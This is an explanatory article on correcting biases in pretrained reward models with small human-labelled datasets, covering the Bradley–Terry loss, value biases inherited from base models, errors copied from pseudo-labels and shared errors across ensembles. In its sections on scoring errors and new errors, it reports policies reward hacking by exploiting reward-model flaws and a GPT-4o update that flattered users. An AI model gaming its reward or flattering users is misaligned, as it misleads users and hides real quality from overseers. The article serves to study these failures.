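# Fine-tuning a pretrained reward model on a small human-labelled dataset to correct inherited biases

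## What a reward model is and where corrective fine-tuning fits

A reward model is trained to score the outputs of another AI system, called the policy, so that developers can train the policy to score higher. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT language model and that developers now also apply to images and speech. Human judgements are expensive, so developers first train many reward models on large amounts of scraped or machine-labelled data, and the models learn systematic errors from it. In corrective fine-tuning, developers try to correct these errors by training the pretrained reward model further on a small set of examples that people have carefully labelled.

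### Scores from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so RLHF starts from human choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that these choices are usually comparisons because qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct response, and people find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write the ideal one. Annotators pick the better of two outputs for the same input, and the result is called a preference pair. In one pair from the survey, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources. The annotator prefers the second answer. Lambert notes in a textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the preferred output need not be correct, only better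 than the alternative.

To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a small "head" that produces a single number, the score. They then train the whole network with the Bradley–Terry loss. It rests on the assumption that the probability of people preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

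$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability comes to about 0.73. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the output people actually chose:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If the annotator chose A, the loss is about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is about 1.31, and training pushes B's score up and A's down. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73 because, as Lambert notes, adding a constant to every score does not change the probability, so a single score means little on its own.

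In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic checked these probabilities against human choices. For reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, people preferred the higher-scored response about as often as the formula predicts for each score gap. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The agreement holds for outputs like those in the training data, but Bai and colleagues found serious failures once policy training pushed scores much higher.

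### Scores from a classifier

Other reward models are classifiers, which sort outputs into named classes and need no pairs. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the class the developers want. Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, built one for speech synthesis. Their policy converts text into a sequence of discrete speech tokens, and their reward model uses those tokens to estimate which emotion the speech expresses, among other things. When the instruction asks for happy speech, a probability of 0.9 for "happy" gives a reward of −0.11 and a probability of 0.2 gives −1.61. The reward rises towards a maximum of 0 as the classifier becomes more confident that the speech is happy, whether or not a listener would agree.

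The two forms need different human labels. A scalar reward model learns from judgements about which of two outputs is better, while an emotion classifier learns from single recordings labelled with an emotion. The speech system also uses the reward differently to train the policy. In ordinary RLHF, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Gao and colleagues instead made every step from the policy to the reward differentiable, so they could directly compute how each change in the policy would alter the reward.

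### The order of training

The first stage is base-model pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text or speech. This gives the network general-purpose internal representations but does not train it to tell good outputs from bad ones.

Reward-model pretraining then teaches the model to score, using more data than people could cheaply label. Gao and colleagues ran existing models over more than 13,000 hours of speech and used the results as pseudo-labels, which are labels produced by a model instead of a person. For language, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes 26 million preference pairs curated using both human checking and language-model judges. *GRAM* (2025) starts from unlabelled data. Bai and colleagues had earlier added a stage of preference-model pretraining before training on human feedback.

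Corrective fine-tuning is the third stage, and its dataset is small relative to the data used in earlier stages. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning a pretrained reward model on 150,000 manually labelled examples, each with three outputs ranked by preference. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had 10,000 labelled recordings for *RRPO*, the speech-synthesis paper that is the source of the recipe for correcting a reward model under several regularisers at once. These datasets are small because human labelling is expensive. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) calls the expense of human preference labels a heavy bottleneck, and Lambert gives about 500,000 US dollars as an example of a smaller contract with a data vendor.

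Policy training comes last. Developers normally freeze the reward model during this stage, so any error left after corrective fine-tuning stays for the whole run.

Researchers use "pretraining" for both of the early stages, which causes confusion. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) mean the pretraining of the base model. Wang and colleagues mean the reward model's own large first stage of learning to score. The errors Wang and colleagues describe may come directly from bad pseudo-labels, whereas the biases Christian and colleagues describe are present before the network has seen any quality labels.

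### Two meanings of "bias"

In most of this literature, a bias is a systematic error measured against human judgement. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more such responses, and training collapsed. People do not think an answer is better merely because it contains an apology, so human labels can expose the mistake.

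Christian and colleagues use "bias" differently, to mean a leaning in values where no agreed right answer exists. They compare two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. A human-labelled set can only move such a leaning towards that of the labellers, because there is no agreed right answer to correct it to, as there is with a bonus for apologies.

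Human judgement is inconsistent even about plain errors. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Lambert lists several annotator biases, including preferences for long answers, flattery, and answers that open well. Fine-tuning on their labels can pass these biases on to the reward model.

### Overfitting and regularisation

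A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training set that do not hold for new data. The size of the networks makes this a danger. According to Liu and colleagues, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters represents each input and output as 4,096 numbers, and a simple scoring head gives each number a weight. With fewer than 4,096 preference pairs, some choice of weights will almost always rank every pair as labelled, even if the labels are random. A perfect result on the training set is then no evidence of learning, so developers have to test on examples they held back. Lambert writes that the most common precaution is to train on the data only once.

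Regularisation covers any measure that makes a model less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training data. A regulariser may soften the labels, alter the inputs, or penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Policy training also uses a regulariser, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has drifted from that of a reference model. The KL penalty limits this drift but does not correct the reward model's errors.

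### Why a small scoring error matters

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of doing the task better. A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how an error too rare to notice in testing can still dominate the outcome. A generator produces two ordinary outputs 49% of the time each and a third output 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is a weighted sum of acceptability (60%) and a spurious score that favours the rare output (40%). If the spurious score is 1 for the rare output and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the least acceptable output gets the highest reward.

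Under a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. A smaller λ optimises the policy more strongly for reward.

| Optimisation | Share of the rare output | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.1) | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
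| Hard (λ = 0.02) | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate optimisation against a reward model improves the real result, but hard optimisation ruins it while the reward keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. Bai and colleagues saw this divergence in practice when they split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one while measuring them with the other. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with showing in 2023 that the gap between the reward model's score and true quality grows predictably with optimisation.

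Some reward model errors are harmless. In the simplest case, described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a reward model overrates every output by the same amount and so still ranks them all correctly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove, for a simplified policy and a single input, that misjudging an output has negligible effect if the policy is very unlikely to produce it at the start of training. How unlikely it must be depends on how long training lasts. They also show, in the same setting, that scoring a mediocre output too low can help by stopping the policy from settling on it. The usual accuracy test for reward models misses these differences because it counts every wrongly ranked pair equally.

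A seemingly trivial bias in a reward signal can also affect responses outside the setting where the reward applies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' unusually frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the signal tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, mentions also rose in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward had never applied, by nearly the same proportion as in samples with it.

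### The problem for a small dataset

Corrective fine-tuning has to change the reward model enough to remove old errors without teaching it new ones. Light training on a few thousand labels may not remove an inherited bias, such as extra reward for apologies, but heavier training gives the model more opportunity to learn the quirks of those labels. Wang and colleagues aim to correct biases from the large first stage with the small set, and they add regularisers because the reward model could overfit to that set and develop new biases.

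Fresh human feedback does not rule out new errors either. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes included an extra reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI added this signal alongside its main one rather than fine-tuning an existing reward model. In its assessment, the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

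## How a reward model inherits biases and how long they last

A reward model can inherit biases from base-model pretraining and reward-model pretraining, the two stages before corrective fine-tuning. It can also inherit them from human preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) documents reward models that favour long or jargon-heavy answers.

### Values carried over from the base model

Christian and colleagues expanded the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" into a larger study. They started with exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a prompt. This finds the highest and lowest scorers in the whole vocabulary rather than in a sample. In an earlier search of this kind on ten leading open reward models, the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in token rankings.

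For the new study, researchers gave 54 prompts to ten open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. In varying words, half the prompts asked for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. To save computation, the researchers scored only 263 words, taken from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value. Agency words concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words concern relationships ("friends", "love").

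When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a medium effect. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, which rules out the explanation that Llama-based models give agency words higher scores whatever the question.

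The Llama-based models lean towards agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words. Christian and colleagues infer from these top-scoring tokens that a policy would learn this difference, since policy training favours whatever scores highest.

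A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave mixed results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher than the other family did as answers to "best" and lower as answers to "worst", as expected if the families differ in values. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, however, whichever family ranked the words higher for "best" also ranked them higher for "worst". That looks more like a general tendency to score certain words highly than a difference in values.

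### Tracing the leaning to its source

If the leaning comes from the base models, it should be visible before they are trained to score. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as answers to the same prompts. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned versions and those that had only been pretrained.

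They also compared the language models without choosing the words in advance. Running the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty backwards gives the reward that would turn one model into another:

$$r(y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The formula alone exaggerates differences between the models on tokens that both would almost never produce. For example, a token with a probability of one in a million under Llama and one in a billion under Gemma gets a log ratio of 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. To check this weighted measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure ranked those ten words highest.

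For Gemma and Llama on the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the measure ranked "Freedom" first of about 85,000 tokens and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for every pairing of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap tended to grow with model size, so using a larger base model is not an obvious way to avoid the bias.

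A bias in the base model can thus reach a policy twice, through the policy's starting point and through the reward model. Christian and colleagues leave open exactly how values pass from a base model's representations into the reward model's scores.

### How much preference data it takes

The ten public reward models differ in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same preference pairs with the same settings. Training used two passes through the data, the Bradley–Terry loss, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the full token search on every copy.

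When the two models were trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved copies and stabilised about a third of the way through training, but never closed. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised its score for "choice" and lowered its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

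Further runs used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different dataset. The amount of data mattered much more than its source, and mitigating the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma, and its gap was still open after 106,000 pairs. On the Skywork data, that gap did not narrow and, if anything, widened. A wide gap also remained between public Llama- and Gemma-based models that other developers had trained on over 630,000 pairs, with a regulariser that preserves the base model's abilities.

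Christian and colleagues cite a parallel study by Murthy and colleagues (2026), which tracked value trade-offs in language models during RLHF. It also found that the differences between base models were largest at the start and narrowed but did not disappear.

Corrective fine-tuning may use less data than even the smallest of these runs, as Wang and colleagues did with 10,000 recordings. But the runs used ordinary preference pairs, which nobody had selected to counter a bias towards agency or communion. Few annotators ever compare one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world, so most of the labels probably had little bearing on the scores under test. The 100,000 figure is an estimate of how much general data it takes to dilute a bias that the data hardly address, and does not show how many well-chosen examples a developer would need.

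The figure may also vary with other conditions. The training runs covered two dimensions of value and models of only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and Christian and colleagues expect that correcting many dimensions at once could take more data. Training all the weights instead of LoRA's added matrices might also change the figure. The one-word format is less of a concern, because the earlier token-search study also looked for high-scoring answers several tokens long and found the same qualitative pattern. A closed gap would show only that two models agree, and both could still differ from the annotators' views.

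### Abilities and writing style

Some of what a reward model inherits from its base model is useful. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on several bases with the same data and found that the base overwhelmingly determined performance in some subjects. In mathematics, reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat ones built on Llama-family models with 70 billion, consistent with Qwen's own strength in the subject. The base's later training also mattered. Two sets of reward models had different strengths even though their bases both descended from Llama 3.1 8B, because those bases had gone through different instruction training.

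Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train one policy. The policy performed significantly worse when the reward model came from a different model lineage, even if the reward model scored well on their benchmark. They recommend building the reward model from a model in the policy's lineage. This has a drawback, because they also found that reward models rank outputs from their own lineage slightly higher on average.

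In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models favour or penalise the styles of particular language models. For 4,800 responses, they calculated how much more probable each one was under a given language model than under a panel of others, and correlated the result with the reward. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1, in all five reward models tested, but for particular language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, accounting for 4% to 16% of the variance in reward rankings. A policy that writes in a style its reward model overrates could therefore gain reward without improving its answers.

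Three of the five reward models used the same Skywork training pipeline on different bases, which gives a rough test of how much the base matters for plain errors. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The model built on Qwen3 8B then favoured the user's wrong answer 24% of the time, compared with 31% for the one on Llama 3.1 8B and 43% for the one on the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. A reward model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 8B, with its own data and training, favoured the wrong answer 58% of the time. For this error, changing the training made more difference than switching between two bases of the same size, so a developer cannot attribute every fault in a reward model to its base.

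### Errors copied from machine-made labels

Machine-made labels introduce errors more directly. A teacher model labels the data, and a student, here the reward model, trains to reproduce the labels. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, explains that the usual cross-entropy loss, which penalises the student for giving the label a low probability, turns the teacher's errors into the student's targets. Even a poor student rarely starts out making the same mistakes as its teacher, because different models tend to err differently, but it learns those mistakes by training on the teacher's labels.

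The damage from a teacher's labelling errors depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a teacher labels 100 of 1,000 angry recordings as happy. If the 100 are random, a student trained on these labels can identify them only by memorising them. Otherwise, its loss is lowest when it gives every angry recording a 10% probability of being happy, so it still labels them all angry. If the 100 are instead exactly the recordings that contain a sharp breath, the student can learn to identify them, and its loss is lowest when it labels them happy with near certainty.

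The teacher made the same number of errors in both cases, but they affect policy training very differently. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "happy", angry speech receives −2.30 in the first case. In the second, angry speech with a sharp breath receives almost the maximum of 0, so the policy can learn to raise its reward by adding a sharp breath to angry speech.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also distinguishes random from systematic error in human annotators, whose condition while labelling can push their choices in a consistent direction. Neural networks often tolerate much random label noise, but standard training does not remove a systematic error. In the paper's example, a small bias raises the probability of preferring one response from 0.50 to 0.53, which adds 0.12 to the difference between the two scores under the Bradley–Terry formula. Few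 accuracy tests would detect this change, though policy training can make it more visible.

Reward models for text often learn from the judgements of other language models, which differ in whether they favour their own writing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own outputs, nine marked them down, and three showed almost no effect. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's bias before trying to correct for it. A judge can also pass on a preference through labels on unrelated material. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love a certain animal and used it to choose between sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on those choices, became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

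### A speech reward model trained on pseudo-labels

The reward model that Wang and colleagues set out to correct learned its scoring from pseudo-labels. Gao and colleagues built the original version from SenseVoice, a speech recogniser, replacing its front end so that it took speech tokens as input instead of audio. They added a separate output for each task and trained the model on 13,000 hours of audio from an in-house speech-recognition collection.

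The model emotion2vec labelled the emotion in each recording, another model estimated the speaker's age and gender, and others rated sound quality and marked events in the audio. The student learned emotion, gender and quality with cross-entropy loss, so any mistake a teacher made on these tasks became a training target. *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same multi-task reward as part of a larger speech system from the same team at Alibaba.

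After training, Gao and colleagues tested the reward model on public datasets and compared it with a published reference model for each task.

| Task | Measure | Reward model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English transcription | Word error rate (lower is better) | 11.3% | 8.67% |
| Chinese transcription | Word error rate (lower is better) | 7.70% | 7.59% |
| Sound quality | Correlation with quality ratings | 0.65 | 0.61 |
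| Emotion (English) | Weighted accuracy | 66.0% | 72.8% |
| Age | Accuracy | 65.8% | 58.8% |
| Gender | Accuracy | 92.5% | 82.5% |

The model did better than the reference on quality, age and gender. It did much worse on emotion, the task that matters most for expressive speech, getting about a third of the English test wrong. Wang and colleagues later reported its accuracy on two Mandarin test sets as 50.9% and 64.4%.

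Some of these weaknesses may not come from the teacher models. Gao and colleagues attribute the weaker transcription to information that speech tokens lose compared with raw audio, and the same loss could affect emotion recognition. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues compared the reward model's mistakes with those of emotion2vec on the same recordings, which would have shown how many it had copied. Wang and colleagues mention only "potential biases" from pretraining. There is good reason to expect that this reward model copied systematic errors from its teachers, but nobody has measured this.

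One of Gao and colleagues' tests could not have revealed inherited biases, because it was scored by emotion2vec, the same model that had labelled the reward model's training data. The test measured whether a policy trained against the reward model produced speech with the right emotion. Accuracy on sad Mandarin speech, for example, rose from 52% to 76%. If emotion2vec had mislabelled some sound as sad and the reward model had learned the error, a policy that exploited it would have scored well with both models.

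### When several models share an error

Combining several reward models reduces their mistakes to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose each of n models gives an output its true score plus a shared bias b and an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The average of their scores is then off by b plus a random error with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 25 models, that standard deviation falls to 0.2, but b is unchanged.

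Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much pretraining affects a reward model. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model on the same human-labelled data with five further seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, with nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data.

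The differences appeared when one reward model selected the best of several sampled answers and the others scored that answer. Models from the same pretraining run scored it higher than models from other runs did, so they had partly repeated the first model's overestimate. Given 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first more than half the time. The preference data evidently left much of each model's scoring to be determined by the pretraining run. This may also explain why Llama- and Gemma-based models score love and freedom differently even when trained on identical preference pairs.

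The finding also changes how to interpret the split-data test by Bai and colleagues, because both of its reward models had base models with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the test may therefore have understated reward hacking, since the reward model used to evaluate the policy could make the same errors as the one used to train it.

Averaging five reward models from different pretraining runs helped. On a summarisation task, when the largest reward models were used to choose the best of many samples, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for one model. But the models from different runs still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy against their average, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly half,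 although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries also doubled in length.

The T5 models were small by present standards, with at most 3 billion parameters, and differed only in their seeds. Later work has mostly confirmed the conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of reward models grows, a policy trained against them converges on the policy that suits their average score. If the reward models share a bias, their average score is biased too.

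Using models from different developers is a stronger precaution than changing the seed, but their errors also overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because an event that surprises everybody makes every forecast miss in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem in its benchmark tests by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or an architecture, or were similar in size.

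More accurate models also shared more of their errors. A developer who replaces weak teachers with the best available should get fewer wrong labels, but the teachers will more often agree on the wrong labels that remain, so comparing their labels will miss them.

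## What a small set of human labels can correct

Human labels can expose errors that a group of models shares, but developers can afford only a few labels. Small human-labelled datasets have still changed the scores of reward models trained on millions of examples. Researchers have mostly measured this effect when adapting a model to a new task, which is different from removing an inherited bias. Adaptation succeeds if the model predicts more of the new labels correctly. A model can do this while keeping an old bias, as long as the bias rarely changes which output the model scores highest.

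### Preference-model pretraining and "unscrambling"

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced preference-model pretraining to get more from scarce human comparisons. Language models first learned to score text from millions of pairs taken from the web, such as more and less popular answers on Stack Exchange, or Wikipedia passages before and after an editor reverted vandalism. The models then trained on a small dataset for each of seven test tasks, which included ranking summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and several kinds of moral judgement.

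When the final stage used 500 pairs, the extra pretraining clearly improved accuracy in models with more than about 1 billion parameters, but smaller models did not seem to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. The web data often had little obvious similarity to the test tasks, so the models must have learned something general about telling better text from worse.

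The format of the pretraining data also affected accuracy after fine-tuning. In the ordinary ranked format, a model learns to score text A above text B. Askell and colleagues converted each pair into two comparisons, each using a single text. The model learns to score A labelled "good" above A labelled "bad", and B labelled "bad" above B labelled "good". After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models pretrained this way were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than models pretrained on rankings. After 5,000 pairs, the advantage was about 2 points.

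Their explanation is that ranked pretraining gives the model a fixed order of texts. If the new task orders texts differently, fine-tuning has to "unscramble" the old order before the model can learn the new one. The single-text comparisons never set one text's score against another's, so fine-tuning has less to undo. An experiment with synthetic data appeared to confirm this, although the converted dataset also contained twice as many comparisons.

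Askell and colleagues' results suggest that corrective fine-tuning on a few hundred labels leaves part of a biased ranking in place, and that a few thousand labels leave less of it. This evidence is indirect because they measured accuracy on new tasks and did not track any particular bias.

### Why a few labels can change many scores

The score from a simple scoring head is a weighted sum of the model's internal features, and training on a preference pair with the Bradley–Terry loss changes the weight on feature k by

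$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,(1-p)\,(h_k^{\text{chosen}} - h_k^{\text{rejected}})$$

where η is the step size, p is the probability that the model gave to the output people chose, and h is the value of the feature in each output.

Suppose a model represents whether an answer is correct and whether it contains an apology, each as 0 or 1, and gives these features weights of 1.0 and 1.5. A wrong answer with an apology then scores 1.5, and a correct answer without one scores 1.0. The model gives the correct answer a 0.38 probability of being preferred, but an annotator prefers it. With a step size of 0.5, training on this one pair raises the weight on correctness to 1.31 and lowers the weight on apologies to 1.19. Any correct answer without an apology now scores higher than a wrong answer with one. Real models spread such features over thousands of numbers and are trained with much smaller steps, so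 they need many more pairs, but each label still affects the scores of outputs that nobody has labelled.

By the same formula, if both answers in a pair apologise, or neither does, the difference for that feature is zero and the label does not change its weight. In a set of 1,000 pairs of which 1% differ in this respect, only ten carry direct information about the apology bonus. The other 990 can reduce the bonus's relative influence by raising the weight on correctness, but this is slow, as with the value gap that took about 100,000 ordinary pairs to mitigate. Developers can waste fewer labels by using counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the suspect feature. The effects on different features are harder to separate when training also changes the layers below, because the features themselves then shift.

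All this assumes that the useful features exist before fine-tuning. In *Limited Preference Data?*, researchers used 1,000 preference pairs to build reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta had trained to follow instructions but not to score answers. For one reward model, they trained the whole Llama model. For another, they froze it and trained only a small network on its embeddings, the numbers it computes for each text. Each reward model then chose the best of 16 answers, and a separate reward model from Skywork scored the choices.

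On dialogue data, the small network's choices scored 1.43 and the fully trained model's scored 1.49. On summaries of Reddit posts, the small network did better, scoring 0.78 against 0.69. Most of what the model could learn from 1,000 labels was evidently a new way to use representations it already had. The test is weaker evidence about bias, since the Skywork model that scored the choices could share errors with the models under test.

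The researchers then enlarged the dataset eightfold by adding small random changes to a compressed version of the embeddings, which raised the dialogue score from 1.43 to 2.20. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the synthetic pairs approximately keep the original order of preference. The method works because of this property, but the new pairs therefore repeat any wrong labels. If the original thousand pairs contain no evidence against an apology bonus, eight thousand variations on them are unlikely to contain any.

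### Adapting a pretrained reward model to a new task

*GRAM* gives the clearest figures on adaptation. Its reward model, also called GRAM, reads two responses and predicts "A" or "B" to indicate which is better. The model first learned to write two responses to each prompt, then learned to choose between responses using general preference data. Both stages used 400,000 pairs, but the preference labels were left out of the first stage, which doesn't need them.

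The researchers then fine-tuned GRAM on 1,000 to 10,000 labels for a specific task. With 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, it reached 75.6% accuracy, against 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000 pairs in the dataset. GRAM needed far fewer summary labels to get this close partly because it had already learned from general preference labels.

A further experiment used 100,000 examples without preference labels, followed by 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries. Only the content of the unlabelled data varied.

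| Unlabelled data used first | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General data with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General data including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Without the first stage, a model trained on 5,000 labels scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so a capable language model is not always enough. Adding a first stage with unrelated data closed more than half of the gap to the best result, and using data from the right domain closed the rest. Askell and colleagues also found that matching the data helped. When they replaced the worse comment in each Reddit pair with model-written text, the pretraining transferred better to two tests that also contained model-written text. A small human-labelled set should therefore correct errors most easily in the kinds of output that earlier training covered well.

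In these tests, the held-out labels came from the same dataset as the training labels. If the annotators shared a preference for longer summaries, for example, a model that learned that preference would score higher. The 75.6% therefore measures how well GRAM learned to match those annotators' judgments, including their biases.

### A very large first stage and a short second one

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* describes POLAR, a method with a more extreme division of labour. In the first stage, two language models drawn at random from a pool of 184 continue the same piece of text. The first model writes two continuations and the second writes one. The reward model receives one of the first model's continuations as a reference and learns to score that model's other continuation above the second model's. Nobody has to judge which text is better, so the researchers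 could generate 3.6 trillion tokens of training data for a reward model with 7 billion parameters.

The second stage uses human judgement. Company staff with relevant expertise ranked the three outputs in each of the 150,000 labelled examples. The best output serves as the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. Pretraining the larger model took 175 hours on 912 GPUs, while fine-tuning took about half an hour on 16, so pretraining used roughly 20,000 times as many GPU-hours.

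The researchers tested each stage without the other. A smaller, 1.8-billion-parameter version agreed with human preferences 66.3% of the time after pretraining alone and 74.0% after fine-tuning. Its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 85.5% on creative writing but fell from 92.3% to 69.2% on reasoning. That fall would be a serious new error if it were real, but 12 and 9 correct answers out of 13 give the same percentages, so it may reflect only a few questions.

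Reward models trained only on the human-labelled data predicted preferences well but were worse for training a policy than models that were also pretrained. The policy started with an average of 56.5 on 20 benchmarks. Training against the full 7-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 63.2, and training against the version without pretraining raised it to 60.8. The labelled data alone produced nearly two thirds of the improvement, or about half with the smaller reward model. Checking only accuracy on preference pairs would have missed much of what pretraining contributed.

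POLAR's pretraining rewards resemblance to a reference, whatever the reference's quality. The researchers did not measure how much of this tendency survives fine-tuning, but one of their examples suggests that some does. They asked how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry" and supplied a one-sentence reference with the correct number, three. An exact copy of the reference scored 0.69, and a copy with the wrong number scored −9.52. A correct answer that first spelled out the word scored −6.48, much closer to the wrong copy than to the exact one. Annotators might also prefer the shorter answer, and one example cannot establish a bias. Still, training a policy on such scores would strongly encourage it to imitate the wording of its references.

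### What counts as small, and as high quality

There is no agreed threshold between a small set and a large one. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) is in the middle of the range. It used human labels for 6% of one dataset and 7% of another, and a language model labelled the rest.

| Work | Human-labelled set | Earlier or accompanying training data |
|---|---|---|
| *Limited Preference Data?* | 1,000 pairs in the main tests | No earlier training to score |
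| Askell and colleagues | 500 and 5,000 pairs | Millions of pairs from the web |
| *GRAM* | 1,000 to 10,000 pairs | 400,000 general pairs |
| Xu and colleagues | About 6,500 and 9,700 pairs | Labels from GPT-4o |
| Wang and colleagues | 10,000 recordings | Pseudo-labelled speech |
| *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* | 150,000 ranked triples | Up to 3.6 trillion tokens of model output |

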